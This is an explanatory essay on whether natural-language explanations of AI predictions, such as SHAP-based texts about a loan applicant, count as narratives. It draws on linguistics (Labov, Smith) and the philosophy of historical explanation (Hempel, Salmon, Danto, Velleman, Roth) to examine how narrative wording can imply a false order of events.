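# Narrative and Descriptive Explanations of AI Predictions

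## How AI predictions are explained in words

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to show people why a machine learning model produced a particular output. Much of the work deals with single predictions, such as the refusal of a loan or a forecast that a student will fail. Explanation methods usually produce numbers or charts, and a growing number of systems turn these into sentences. An *XAI Description* lists which facts about the case counted and by how much. An *XAI Narrative* connects those facts into an account of how the prediction came about. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that explanations should be narratives, and they offer seven automatic measures of how narrative a text is. Both work at the University of Antwerp, which has produced much of the research on such narratives.

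### Why a model needs explaining

Even the people who build these models find them hard to interpret. Cedro and Martens use a *random forest*, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree classifies a case through a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the loan above 4,000? is the applicant under 25?), and the forest combines the results. One tree is easy to follow, but a forest of a hundred has no single chain of reasoning to read, because each tree is grown on a different random sample of past cases and has its own questions in its own order. For their loan data, Cedro and Martens tried forests of between 2 and 250 trees and kept the one that best separated good borrowers from bad on a validation set. Its performance was modest. Given one good and one bad borrower, it would rank the pair correctly about two times in three (an AUC, the usual score for this, of 0.67, where guessing gives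 0.50).

Some practitioners choose models simple enough to inspect, such as short lists of rules. But black-box models, which can't be inspected this way, are often more flexible and accurate, according to Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. This creates demand for *post-hoc* explanations, which researchers compute after training the model. The law can also require explanations. The European Union's AI Act counts credit scoring as a high-risk use, and according to Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, its Article 86 entitles anyone subject to a decision based on such a system to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role.

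### SHAP values

The most popular post-hoc explanation for tabular data is the SHAP value. For each prediction, every feature (an input to the model, such as the applicant's age) gets a number. Its sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the model's output, and its size shows by how much.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a house with 2,090 square feet of living space, where the SHAP value of that feature is 16,382. This means the living space adds about $16,400 to the price the model predicts, and a second floor of 983 square feet adds another $16,200. The prediction equals the *base value*, which is the model's average prediction, plus the SHAP values of all the features (*Quality Without Usefulness*, 2026). A feature's effect can depend on which other features the calculation has already taken into account, so SHAP averages the effect over all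 the orders in which they could enter. SHAP values describe only the model, so they don't show whether buyers really pay more for space.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, write that SHAP assigns a number to every feature, often producing dozens of numbers and sometimes hundreds, and that data scientists struggle to explain the result to customers.

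### One loan applicant, two texts

Cedro and Martens illustrate the two forms of text with a case from the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany that is a standard test case in the field. The applicant is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car (euros in the paper, though the loans date from the time of the Deutsche Mark). The forest predicts that she is a good credit risk. These are the SHAP values:

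| Feature | Value | SHAP value | Pushes toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 | +0.13 | bad risk |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 | good risk |
| Housing | rent | −0.04 | good risk |
| Purpose | car | −0.03 | good risk |
| Sex | female | −0.03 | good risk |

A plus sign alone does not show which outcome a feature favours. The credit amount has a positive value, and in Cedro and Martens's narrative it counts against the applicant, so a positive value must mean a push toward bad risk. The last column follows that reading. The five values sum to −0.09, a net push toward good risk, which fits the prediction. Cedro and Martens call it a "high credit risk prediction" in the caption, which looks like a slip. The sum is only part of the calculation, since the base value and the remaining features also count.

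After the prediction, the description lists five features in order of importance, each in a sentence with the same pattern. It begins with "The most important feature is Credit amount", along with the feature's value and SHAP contribution, then moves to "The second most important feature is Age", and so on down to sex in fifth place. The sentences could appear in any order without losing information, because the ordinal numbers give the ranking. The description includes every figure but doesn't explain what the signs mean. Someone who reads that the model predicts good risk, and then that the credit amount contributed +0.13, will naturally conclude that the size of the loan helped the applicant.

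The narrative covers the same five features in the same order but omits the SHAP values. The model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, which on its own "pushes the decision toward bad credit risk". Her age is "the strongest counterweight". Then, "building on that shift", her status as a renter reduces the concern further, the car and her sex add smaller effects in the same direction, and "as a result" the favourable factors outweigh the credit amount. This matches the SHAP values, which total −0.22 for the four favourable features and +0.13 for the credit amount. The reader learns which way each feature pushed the prediction and which side prevailed, but can no longer tell that age alone nearly cancels the credit amount, or that housing had a third of the effect of age.

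The narrative also adds a sequence that is not in the five numbers. It describes the model starting somewhere, then a shift occurring, then a further factor building on that shift. SHAP values differ in size but have no order in time, and the narrative makes their ranking by size read like an order of events.

### How software writes the text

The simplest way to put such numbers into words is a template, a ready-made sentence with blanks. TalkToModel, a dialogue system built by Slack and colleagues, uses templates. A user types a question, such as how important body mass index is for a diabetes prediction. A language model translates the question into a small formal language, similar to a database query language. A second component runs the query, computing feature attributions if needed, and the program inserts the results into its templates. Slack and colleagues chose templates over free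 generation to avoid showing invented content to users in high-stakes settings. They tested the system with doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers.

For the loan applicant, Cedro and Martens obtained one long sentence from TalkToModel. (In this second version of the example, the loan's duration, 24 months, replaces its purpose, also at −0.03.) The sentence says that the credit amount "has a positive influence on the prediction" and that age and the other features have a negative one, and it gives each feature's rank. The signs are more confusing here than in the description above, because the sentence opens with a prediction of good credit risk, so "positive influence" almost certainly suggests that the amount supported that prediction. A template keeps out invented facts, but it does not guarantee that a lay reader will draw the right conclusion.

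Explingo, which Zytek and colleagues developed at MIT, uses a language model to explain predictions in a style the user chooses. The user writes about three to five short sample explanations in that style. The Narrator (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives some of these samples, the new case's features with their values and SHAP contributions, and a line on what the model predicts. It then writes the explanation. A second component, the Grader, uses a language model to score the explanation for accuracy, completeness and similarity to the samples' style, and a word count to score its brevity. An operator can set the system to withhold explanations that score too low and show the usual chart instead.

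Without samples to imitate, the texts scored 4.0 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2.5 for style. With five hand-written samples, the style score rose to 3.6 and accuracy fell to 3.1. The best balance, 3.8 for accuracy and 3.7 for style, came from one hand-written sample plus three that the system had generated and the Grader had approved. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to grading errors. Zytek and colleagues suspect that the Grader marked phrases such as "the larger file size" as wrong because it had no typical sizes to compare them with.

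Zytek and colleagues call all of this output "narratives", a term they use for any explanation in natural language. Cedro and Martens would call Explingo's text for the loan applicant a description. It is a single sentence in which the credit amount "increases the predicted value" while age, housing, duration and sex decrease it. Cedro and Martens attribute this to the samples, which the language model follows so strictly that it can write little else.

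Martens and colleagues' system, XAIstories, prompts GPT-4 to write a plausible, fluent story about why a model could have predicted a particular outcome. The prompt includes a description of the dataset, an explanation of how SHAP works, the predicted class, and a table with the case's feature values and SHAP values. The story should focus on the features with the largest SHAP values, be at most eight sentences long, and end with a summary. A version for images starts from *counterfactuals*, which are changes to the input that would alter the prediction.

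The word "plausible" encourages the language model to supply reasons of its own. The version of the prompt that Cedro and Martens print tells the model to suggest why a feature contributed in a certain direction and to try to bring in "external knowledge". For the loan applicant, the model wrote that her credit amount is above average "but may signal confidence in repayment ability". That reason does not come from the SHAP values, and it fits poorly with a value of +0.13, which counted against her. Language models also make factual errors. In a loan story that Martens and colleagues give as an example, about a different applicant, GPT-4 wrote that a tenant lived in "their own house".

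The basic procedure has changed little since. Van den Bulck and colleagues still rank the features by SHAP value, put the top ones into a prompt with the applicant's profile, and have a language model write the explanation. They also add the averages for accepted applicants so that the text can compare the applicant with them. Other recent systems divide the writing among several language-model agents, as He and Martens do in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026). *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) also uses several agents and adapts the text to its audience. It warns that an explanation can read coherently while its connection to the underlying attribution values weakens, a risk that applies to all of these systems.

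### From a call for structure to a definition

Calls for narrative explanations predate these systems. Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, argued that explanations of AI reasoning need "a good narrative and causal structure", in which causal, argumentative or other relations link the facts. Martens and colleagues had a working system by 2023. A year later, *GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) added formal definitions and extended the approach to graph neural networks, which are models that learn from items and the connections between them.

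An XAI Narrative is defined as a "structured, story-like representation of a model's prediction" that shows how the key features relate to one another in context. An XAI Description is "a static presentation of key features or attributes" that gives only facts, without context. The distinction comes from research on science communication, especially that of Michael Dahlstrom, who argues that cause and effect hold a narrative together. Breaking a narrative into pieces changes their meaning or makes the whole incoherent, while a description can be broken up without either problem. In one example, a model places a basketball player in the high-salary group based on his statistics and Twitter connections. The description lists the number of games he played with an importance of 0.561. In the narrative, playing in more games "often signals competence and reliability", traits that go with higher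 pay.

The border between narratives and descriptions was less clear. In an appendix, Cedro and Martens sort the output of other groups' systems into the two classes. One text explains that a model moved a research paper from the class "Probabilistic Methods" to "Reinforcement Learning" because two neighbouring papers in the citation network had changed class, which "strongly influences the classification". They count it as a description because, they say, such texts lack context and do not illustrate cause and effect. Yet the passage consists almost entirely of causes and effects, linked by "due to" and "thus", so another reader using the same definitions could have classed it as a narrative.

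The 2026 paper is an attempt to replace that kind of judgement with something a computer can check. Its thesis is that explanations of AI predictions should be narratives, because a list of influential features leaves readers to work out for themselves why the prediction occurred. Cedro and Martens name four properties that a narrative explanation should have:

- *Continuous structure*: the text has a beginning, a middle and an end, and connecting words tie its sentences together.
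- *Cause-effect mechanisms*: the text identifies what led to what, and so makes clear why the model arrived at this prediction.
- *Linguistic fluency*: the prose runs naturally, without repetitive, list-like phrasing.
- *Lexical diversity*: the vocabulary is varied, with active verbs for what each feature did.

Of the four properties of narrative explanations, only cause-effect mechanisms concern what a text asserts about the prediction. Structure, fluency and vocabulary concern how the text is arranged and worded, so a text could have all three whatever it asserted. Cedro and Martens turn each property into a rule that a user can add to a language model's prompt, and they divide their seven measures among the four properties. In later work from Antwerp, Van den Bulck and colleagues use the distinction between narrative and descriptive explanations to separate narratives from earlier systems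 that only restated attribution scores in prose.

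## Narrative and description as kinds of text

Linguists distinguish narrative from description mainly by what a passage is about. A narrative reports events that happened one after another, while a description reports how things are. Linguists test for the difference using grammar and meaning, and give little weight to fluency or variety of vocabulary. Their tests are therefore a useful outside check on the two loan texts, since three of Cedro and Martens's four properties concern only arrangement and wording.

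### The smallest possible narrative

The best-known definition of narrative goes back to a 1967 paper by the linguists William Labov and Joshua Waletzky. They wanted to record everyday speech in New York and got the most natural talk by asking people about things that had happened to them. In Labov's 1997 restatement of their framework, a narrative of personal experience reports events from the speaker's life in clauses that follow the order of the events.

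The test for whether two clauses do this is to reverse them. If a listener then takes the events to have happened in a different order, there is a *temporal juncture* between the clauses. A narrative needs at least one juncture, so the shortest possible narrative has two clauses. Johnstone (2016), writing on Labov's method, gives the example "I punched this boy/ and he punched me". The reversed clauses still tell a story, but in that story the other boy started the fight.

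Only some clauses can take part in a juncture. In English they are main clauses with a verb in the simple past, the past progressive, or the present tense standing in for the past ("so he comes up to me"). Negatives, futures and clauses with "might" or "would" don't qualify, because they don't report anything that happened. Labov's main example is a sailor's story about a bar in South America. He was drinking at a table when a Norwegian sailor came over and accused him of sitting with his woman. He shoved the Norwegian and told him to go away, then found himself on the floor with his throat cut. He also mentions that everyone at the table was a shipmate, a clause that could go anywhere in the story because it was true throughout.

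A speaker can also show the order of events with words such as "before" and "after", or with the past perfect. Reversing the clauses may then leave that order unchanged, so a text that fails the test may still contain events.

A full narrative has more parts:

- The *abstract* is an opening clause that sums up the whole sequence.
- The *orientation* gives the time, the place, the people and what they were doing at the start.
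- The *complicating action* consists of the clauses with temporal juncture. Each one answers the question "and then what happened?"
- The *evaluation* conveys what the events meant for people's needs and wishes. It often does so by comparing them with something that did not happen.
- The *resolution* is the outcome. Labov defines it only after identifying the story's "most reportable event".
- The *coda* brings the listener back to the present.

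The complicating action is the only part that a narrative must have.

### Five modes of discourse

Labov's definition identifies narrative but doesn't classify other kinds of text. In *Modes of Discourse* (2003), Carlota Smith sorts passages of two or more sentences into five modes, based on the kind of situation the clauses introduce and how the passage moves forward. A novel or newspaper article usually switches between several modes.

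| Mode | What the clauses introduce | How the passage moves forward |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Particular events and states | Time advances from one event to the next |
| Report | Events, states and some generalisations | Time shifts, always counted from the moment of reporting |
| Description | States and ongoing events | Through space, across a scene or object, while time stands still |
| Information | Mostly generalisations | From one thing to another within the subject, outside time |
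| Argument | Facts, propositions and generalisations | From one thing to another within the subject, outside time |

In a narrative, only completed events move time forward, so "Mary walked" does but "Mary was walking" doesn't. Tense also works differently in each mode. Narratives conventionally stay in the past tense throughout, so the tense mostly signals that the story is continuing. News reports switch tense often because each event has its own distance from the present. In a description, the tense refers to a time the text has already set. The information mode is close to what writing teachers call exposition.

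Smith cites experiments by Faigley and Meyer (1983), who asked untrained readers to sort texts by type. When genre and subject matter were held constant, the readers' groupings followed the treatment of time, ranging from texts full of events to texts full of states.

*Text Types*, an entry in the *Living Handbook of Narratology*, distinguishes three types of text. Narrative concerns changes of state in concrete objects, description concerns their states, and argument concerns logical relations between abstract objects. Other scholars list more types (Werlich's 1976 list includes exposition and instruction), and no system is generally accepted. According to the entry, a verb's dictionary meaning doesn't settle what a passage is about, which bears directly on the loan texts. For example, "stand" is a static verb, but the clause "her daughter stood in the door" reports an event if it comes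 just after a murderer looks up from the victim. Conversely, verbs of action can describe a state, such as a habit.

### Reordering the loan texts

The loan description still works in any order, and the prediction is the only event in it. For example, "The second most important feature is Age" describes a state.

Some changes in order break the loan narrative. If the sentence about housing comes before the sentence about age, the reader learns that the credit amount pushes the decision toward bad risk, and then that, "building on that shift", the applicant's status as a renter "further softens" the concern. But nothing has softened it yet. Reversing the two punches produced a new and coherent story, whereas this change produces a faulty cross-reference. A legal contract would break in the same way if someone moved a clause that began "in that case".

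The text still reads smoothly if the sentence about the car and the applicant's sex comes before the one about housing. A reader who takes the wording literally will now believe that the model considered the car first and the housing afterwards, so on a strict reading of Labov's test, the text has a temporal juncture. But both versions fit the SHAP values equally well, because those values have no order in time.

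Removing the linking phrases leaves five claims. Four give the direction and rough strength of the effects of the credit amount, age, renting, and the car and the applicant's sex together. The fifth is that the favourable features outweigh the credit amount. The claims can appear in any of 120 orders without a change in meaning. The fifth depends on the others only as a sum depends on its terms, so it could also come first.

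One might reply that something does change as the text goes on, namely the balance between good and bad risk. The closest thing to this in the numbers is a running total of the SHAP values, where a plus means a push toward bad risk:

| Order of telling | Running total after each feature |
|---|---|
| Amount, age, housing, car, sex | +0.13, +0.01, −0.03, −0.06, −0.09 |
| Amount, age, car, sex, housing | +0.13, +0.01, −0.02, −0.05, −0.09 |
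| Age, housing, car, sex, amount | −0.12, −0.16, −0.19, −0.22, −0.09 |

In the first order, the one the narrative uses, housing turns the running total in the applicant's favor. In the second, the car does. In the third, the total is never against her, and the credit amount only reduces her margin at the end. All three orders end at the same total, so the early setback and the recovery in the narrative come from the order in which the factors are presented.

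A text can therefore have narrative wording without narrating events. Labov called a similar form in everyday speech pseudo-narrative, and gave recipes and apartment layouts as examples. Someone describing an apartment may say that you come in, then you pass the kitchen, then you reach the bedroom. This sequence follows an imaginary walk, which helps the listener keep track of the rooms. The loan narrative presents the SHAP values in much the same way, from the largest to the smallest. Listeners already know that the rooms themselves don't occur in sequence, but a loan applicant who reads that the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount has no reason to doubt that it did.

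Cedro and Martens themselves require more than narrative wording. In a narrative, they write, "meaning depends on the specific ordering of the sequence". Their own example meets this condition only through its linking phrases. (Their automatic check on order measures something else, which is how much harder a shuffled text is for a language model to predict.)

The text has several of Labov's other parts. The opening sentence states the outcome, as an abstract does, and the closing sentence supplies a resolution. Evaluation is missing, because the text contains nothing about what the rating means for a woman who wants to buy a car or what might have happened had she asked for a smaller or larger loan.

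"She applied for a loan, and the model rated her a good risk" is a narrative because it reports two events, and reversing the clauses reverses the order of the events. But it gives no reason for the rating, so temporal order alone doesn't make a text explanatory.

### Exposition or argument?

If the loan texts are not narratives by these tests, they should belong to another category. The XAI Description does not fit neatly into description. It deals with the particulars of a single case, as Smith's descriptive passages do, but it has no scene to move through. It moves down a ranking from one feature to the next, which is how passages in the information mode progress, so in Smith's terms it is a mixture of the two modes.

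The XAI Narrative could reasonably be called an argument. It opens with a verdict, raises one consideration against it and four in its favor, and concludes with "therefore". It also uses words for weighing reasons, such as "counterweight" and "outweigh". *Text Types* also reports the view of the film and literary theorist Seymour Chatman that one text type can serve another. A fable, for example, is a narrative that serves an argument for its moral.

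A text that explains a prediction is better classed as exposition than as argument. An expository text takes the prediction as given and sets out how its parts combine. People argue for claims that are open to doubt, and nobody doubts that the model predicted good risk. Whether the applicant *is* a good risk is open to doubt, but SHAP values give no support for that claim, since they describe only the model. A reader who takes the text as an argument may start to consider whether being 22 is a good reason to lend someone money, and may come away persuaded or indignant about the wrong question. The connectives don't show which class a text belongs to, because "therefore" can introduce either a conclusion or an effect.

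Both loan texts are then expositions, and one has narrative wording. Some scholars would make explanation a separate text type. *Text Types* mentions one such proposal, by David Herman, in which explanation focuses on the causal characteristics of the events a text represents, so this definition again requires events.

### A category or a matter of degree?

The discussion so far has treated a text as either a narrative or not. Early narratology, the academic study of narrative, did the same, as *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) recounts, but the field increasingly treats narrativity as a matter of degree. A novel has stretches with little narrative, and a scientific report may include a short account of what went wrong in the laboratory.

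Piper and Bagga (2025), who detect narrative by computer, quantified this idea in *NarraDetect*. They had three literature students rate 394 five-sentence passages from 18 genres on a scale from 1 to 5. The students rated *agency* (how prominent the people or other agents experiencing the events are), *event sequencing* (how clearly the passage presents events in order) and *world building* (how far the reader can see and feel a world). Their ratings were usually within half a point of one another. The averages formed two clusters, one below 2 and one above 4, with fewer passages between them. That looks more like two categories than a smooth scale, but probably partly because Piper and Bagga deliberately collected clear cases of narrative and non-narrative text, such as flash fiction and legal contracts.

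In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages of web text from a collection used to train language models. They found that narrative features vary continuously and partly independently of one another. They count something as an event only if it happens at a particular time and one can identify what happened and to whom or what. Like Labov, they exclude hypothetical, negated and future events. For neighbouring pairs of events, they judge separately whether one came before the other and whether one caused or enabled the other. A passage's temporal sequence score is the share of its pairs that have a temporal order.

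This procedure partly reconciles the two views, because any two events are either in temporal order or not, while a whole passage is more or less narrative depending on how many of its pairs of events are. The loan narrative would fall at the bottom of this scale. Under the strict definition, its only clear event is the model's classification of the applicant, since "pulls the assessment back" uses an action verb but doesn't report anything that happened at a particular time. With only one event, the passage has no pairs to check for temporal order or causation.

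Explanations tend to score low on these scales even when they don't explain a model. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, gave two small language models 450 pairs of prompts that differed only in what they requested, such as a story or an explanation about a teacher. Two larger models rated the resulting texts on the same three dimensions. For Llama-3.1-8B, stories averaged 4.05 for agency, 3.27 for events and 3.28 for world building, while explanations averaged 1.78, 1.49 and 1.96. Event sequencing was the lowest of the three scores for explanations from both small models. Ordinary explanations therefore differ from stories on these dimensions, including event sequencing, which SHAP values cannot supply.

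Like Piper and Bagga, Cedro and Martens measure narrativity by degree, but they use different criteria. Their four properties are structure, cause and effect, fluency, and varied vocabulary. Events matter only to the first two, and none of the four covers agents or an imaginable world. Piper and Bagga's ratings do not include fluency or varied vocabulary. A well-written essay with no events could score high on Cedro and Martens's properties and near the bottom of Piper and Bagga's scale.

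## When a story explains an outcome

A text can report events in order without explaining the last one. Since the 1940s, philosophers have argued about what a narrative must have to explain its ending, and whether the narrative form itself contributes anything. Cedro and Martens base part of their case for XAI Narratives on this literature.

### From a list of dates to a narrative

Norris, Guilbert and colleagues (2005), in *A Theoretical Framework for Narrative Explanation in Science*, start with the simplest record of the past, the *annal*, which lists events in order of date. Their example begins with Aristophanes writing *Lysistrata* in 411 BC, includes the coronation of William the Conqueror and the birth of Oscar Wilde, and ends with Newfoundland joining Canada in 1949. A *chronicle* is an annal about a single subject. Their example runs from an ancient Greek theory of atoms to Rutherford's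 nucleus in 1911, Bohr's paper on the constitution of atoms in 1913, and wave mechanics. Every entry concerns atoms, but the list doesn't show whether any entry was connected to the one before.

A narrative connects events so that a reader can see how each relates to the others. For instance, it could use the entry for 1911 to explain the entry for 1913. Rutherford's nucleus left physicists with a puzzle, because by the laws they knew, the circling electrons should have lost energy and fallen in. Bohr proposed a rule to prevent this.

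Norris and colleagues collect eight elements of narrative, mostly from literary theory and the philosophy of history. A text is a narrative to the extent that it has them. The last column below applies their list to the loan narrative.

| Element | What it involves | In the loan narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Event-tokens | Particular occurrences, related in time, that change something | One clear case, the prediction |
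| Past time | Events that happened before the telling | None, since the text stays in the present tense |
| Agency | Actors who cause or undergo events and answer for what they do | The model, which "starts by looking" at the credit amount |
| Narrator | Someone who selects events and orders them to make a point | The language model that wrote the text |
| Structure | An imbalance, then complications, then success or failure | A concern about the amount, then relief |
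| Narrative appetite | A wish to know what will happen | Weak, because the verdict comes first |
| Purpose | Helping readers understand the world or other people's experience | Helping them understand a rating |
| Reader | Someone who takes the text as a narrative | Depends on who reads it |

An event-token is a single occurrence, such as one president greeting one prime minister on a certain day, while people greeting each other is an event-type. Norris and colleagues think event-tokens, past time and agency matter most in a narrative, and the loan narrative is weak on all three. A model is a doubtful agent by their standard. They find that Primo Levi's story of a carbon atom, which travels from limestone into a vine, a glass of wine and a human body, loses much of its narrative quality because the atom has no motives.

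A text can explain without these elements. A British report on science teaching included what it called an explanatory story about the particle model of matter. The story explains that salt dissolves when charged particles break free of the crystal, and that iron rusts when particles from the air combine with it. The passage gives causes but mentions no event that happened on a particular occasion, so Norris and colleagues do not count it as a narrative. They contrast it with a popular account of the end of the dinosaurs, in which a herd in what is now Texas wakes, starts to feed and turns in fear as the shock wave from a comet arrives. That account meets nearly all their criteria for a narrative and also explains the extinction.

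"Narrative and Descriptive Explanations of AI Predictions" defines a narrative explanation as one that explains an event by narrating the events that led up to it. Such an explanation cites unique events to explain another unique event, treats some of these events as causes of others, and makes the outcome understandable as part of the series. It would rarely have let anyone predict the outcome. The narrator usually knows the outcome and works back to its causes.

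A story suits a question such as why bighorn sheep evolved in the Rocky Mountains, which happened only once. A calculation can explain why a cannonball lands 2,000 feet away, and the same calculation works for every ball fired in the same way. If the gun points horizontally from a height of 64 feet and the ball leaves it at 1,000 feet per second, the ball takes two seconds to fall (½ × 32 × 2² = 64) and covers 2,000 feet in that time.

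### What has to link the stages

The philosopher Carl Hempel took the cannonball calculation as the pattern for explanation in general. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. Hempel later allowed statistical laws as well, provided they made the event highly probable.

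Historians often tell a story instead, which Hempel called *genetic explanation*. One of his examples comes from the historian Arnold Toynbee. In 1839 the main maternity hospital in Alexandria stood inside the naval arsenal. The governor of Egypt had wanted Western-style warships, so he advertised for Western shipbuilders. They refused to come without their families and good medical care, so he hired Western doctors too. The doctors had time to spare and decided to treat local people, and maternity work was the obvious place to start.

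Toynbee called the result inevitable. Hempel asked why, and answered that each stage leads to the next only through some general principle, for example that people tend to refuse posts where their families would have no doctor. In a passage that Norris and colleagues quote, he writes that a narrative explains only if it "at least tacitly presupposes certain nomic connections" between its stages (*nomic* means lawlike). A yearbook that lists the year's main events in order explains nothing because it has no such connections. A genetic explanation combines laws with description, because at each stage the narrator also adds facts that nothing earlier accounts for but a later stage needs. In Toynbee's story, the shipbuilders' demands explain the doctors' arrival but not their spare time or public spirit.

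Hempel wrote this in reply to Michael Scriven, who had challenged his model in 1959 with a case that became standard. A mayor develops paresis, a late form of syphilis, and we explain this by saying that he had untreated syphilis. Yet only about 25% of untreated patients develop paresis, according to Wesley Salmon in *The Second Decade (1958–67)*, a chapter of his history of theories of explanation. Anyone who knew of the infection should have predicted that the mayor would not develop it. Hempel answered that the infection explains the paresis only if we assume a lawlike causal connection between the two, and Norris and colleagues find this hard to deny. Scriven thought that laws justify explanations but need not be part of them. If a car's radiator bursts after a night at 10°F without antifreeze, the cold is a complete explanation of the damage. The law that water expands on freezing justifies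 that explanation to someone who doubts it.

Both of them are partly right. Anyone who accepts the explanation relies on a general connection, but this connection does not make paresis likely. Paresis occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, so the lack of treatment raised the mayor's risk from zero to about one in four, and treatment would have spared him. This is *causal relevance*, which means that changing the factor would change the outcome or its probability.

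Cedro and Martens take this condition from Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). They quote him as stating that "there is a narrative or genetic type of explanation", which tells the story leading up to an event, and that the story must involve events causally relevant to the one being explained. Their quotation omits the start of his sentence, where he attributes this view to "many authors who deal with explanation in human history". Earlier in the same chapter, he admits to knowing very little about history. The passage is on the last page of *The First Decade (1948–57)*, at the end of a discussion of functions, such as how a jackrabbit's large ears keep it cool. Salmon argues there that explanations by function need a causal basis, and adds that historians' narratives need one too.

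So he reports the narrative type of explanation but asserts only the condition on it. He also concludes that such a narrative "demands some form of causal explanation", which Cedro and Martens leave out. On this view, the causal information explains the outcome, and a narrative is one way of conveying it. That supports narrative form less than the shortened quotation suggests.

Three cases in Salmon's chapter on the following decade show why neither laws nor the right order of events can replace relevance. Someone casts a spell on table salt and puts it in water, and it dissolves, as all salt under this spell does. John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. A barometer falls sharply, and then a storm arrives. Each case would make a short narrative, with true events in the right order and a reliable generalisation behind them. But the salt would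 have dissolved without the spell, and Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills. Holding the barometer's needle still would not have prevented the storm, because changes in the atmosphere cause both the storm and the barometer's fall.

### Hindsight and necessary causes

Arthur Danto, another philosopher of history, pointed out that some descriptions of an event depend on later events. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes something that happened in 1618, but nobody could have known it then, because its truth also depends on what happened up to 1648. Danto called sentences of this kind *narrative sentences*. As Norris and colleagues report, he observed that a chronicler who writes as events unfold claims no knowledge that other people of the time lacked. Even a perfect record made in 1618 would therefore lack sentences that historians need.

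Noël Carroll holds that an earlier event in a narrative must be "at least a necessary or indispensable contribution" to the later one, though it need not be enough to bring the later event about. For example, Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, and Copernicus proposed it again many centuries later. The later discovery shows why the earlier one is worth mentioning, but hindsight alone does not explain anything, and if Aristarchus had no influence on Copernicus, Carroll sees only a coincidence.

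Danto can accept this because his account of explanation does not rest on hindsight alone. He held that a narrative explains a change. For example, a car has no dent, a truck hits it, and then it has a dent. The collision explains how the car became dented. Hindsight helps the narrator choose which change to explain.

Carroll's condition may be too strict. Suppose a second assassin was waiting in case the first missed. The first shot was then not necessary for the victim's death, although a narrative of that shot explains the death. A defender can reply that the shot was necessary for this particular death, at this minute and from this bullet. The reply works, but whether an event meets the condition then depends on how finely one describes the outcome.

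The loan example has the same problem. The five SHAP values sum to −0.09, where a minus means a push toward good risk. Without housing the sum is −0.05, and without the car or the applicant's sex it is −0.06. Only removing her age changes the sign, to +0.03. This test is rough, because SHAP values are averages and the sum leaves out the base value and the remaining features. All five features contributed to the exact score, but age is the only single feature that seems necessary for the rating of good risk. The narrative explains the rating, yet it presents housing, the car and her sex as if they were also necessary.

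The credit amount is a stranger case because it worked against the rating that the narrative explains. Carroll's condition would not count it as a contribution. The philosopher Louis Mink's view of narrative, as Velleman (2003) describes it in *Narrative Explanation*, allows for obstacles. Mink thought that we understand a narrative by grasping its events together in relation to the outcome. The mutiny in *Treasure Island* belongs to the story because it stands in the way of the treasure. But as Velleman notes, a reader can follow such a story without learning why the favourable conditions outweighed the unfavourable ones, which is what a loan applicant wants to know.

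### Emotional shape

Velleman denies that causal connection distinguishes narrative from other ways of recounting events. He takes from Aristotle the story of Mitys, whose murderer died when a statue of Mitys fell on him. This is a good story even if the fall was pure accident, and Carroll's condition cannot account for that. Velleman argues that the events complete an "emotional cadence" in the audience. The murder arouses indignation, and the murderer's death gratifies it.

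He compares this to the way people hear a clock's tick as a beginning and its tock as an end. Some emotions, such as fear, suit beginnings. Fear can arise without warning, and it drives people to act, which leads to further feelings. Grief suits endings because people grieve for something they loved and lost, and no action can remedy the loss. When the ending comes, the audience settles into an attitude toward the whole series of events.

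Velleman counts this as a kind of understanding, and he thinks whether to call it explanation is a matter of terminology. But he warns that people mistake it for knowledge of how the events came about, when they have only sorted out their feelings about them. He is therefore suspicious of lawyers who argue by telling stories, because a jury may believe a well-told story without sufficient reason.

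Velleman concedes that his theory, strictly applied, excludes a famous story from Herodotus. The captive Egyptian king Psammenitus watches without reaction as his daughter passes by as a servant and his son goes to his execution. But when he sees an old servant among the prisoners, he beats his head in grief. Herodotus does not say why, so the audience does not know what to feel. Velleman replies that Herodotus invites readers to complete the story for themselves.

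Toynbee's hospital example is clearly a narrative, though few people will find it moving. Velleman could say that it leads from puzzlement to the satisfaction of discovery, since he counts puzzlement among the emotions that open a story. But the cannonball calculation also answers a puzzle, and nobody would call it a narrative. If solving a puzzle is enough to give an explanation an emotional shape, then emotional shape no longer separates narratives from other explanations.

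The warning holds even if the definition is wrong, and it applies to the loan narrative. The text raises a concern about the size of the loan, softens it, and ends with a favourable verdict. This progression comes only from the order in which the text presents its points. A reader might feel that the matter was settled without having learned anything. Experiments on readers could show how often this happens.

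### Outcomes that need a narrative

Roth (2020), in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*, defends narrative as a form of explanation in its own right. He builds on Danto's idea of narrative sentences, which describe events in light of what came later. For example, only someone who knows the later history can describe events of 1618 as "the outbreak of the Thirty Years War." Without that history, some angry nobles threw three men out of a window in Prague that May, which is a different thing to explain. Roth argues that outcomes like the outbreak of the war can't be separated from the narratives that explain them. Hempel's model requires an outcome to belong to a standard type that a law could cover, and Roth argues that these outcomes don't.

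It is hard to see how anyone could find such a narrative wrong. If the narrative determines what it explains, there is no neutral statement of the outcome to test it against, and two historians who seem to disagree may be explaining different things. Roth maintains that rational evaluation is still possible. Rival narratives share much of their evidence, such as letters, dates and eyewitness reports, so they could be compared by how much of it each accounts for.

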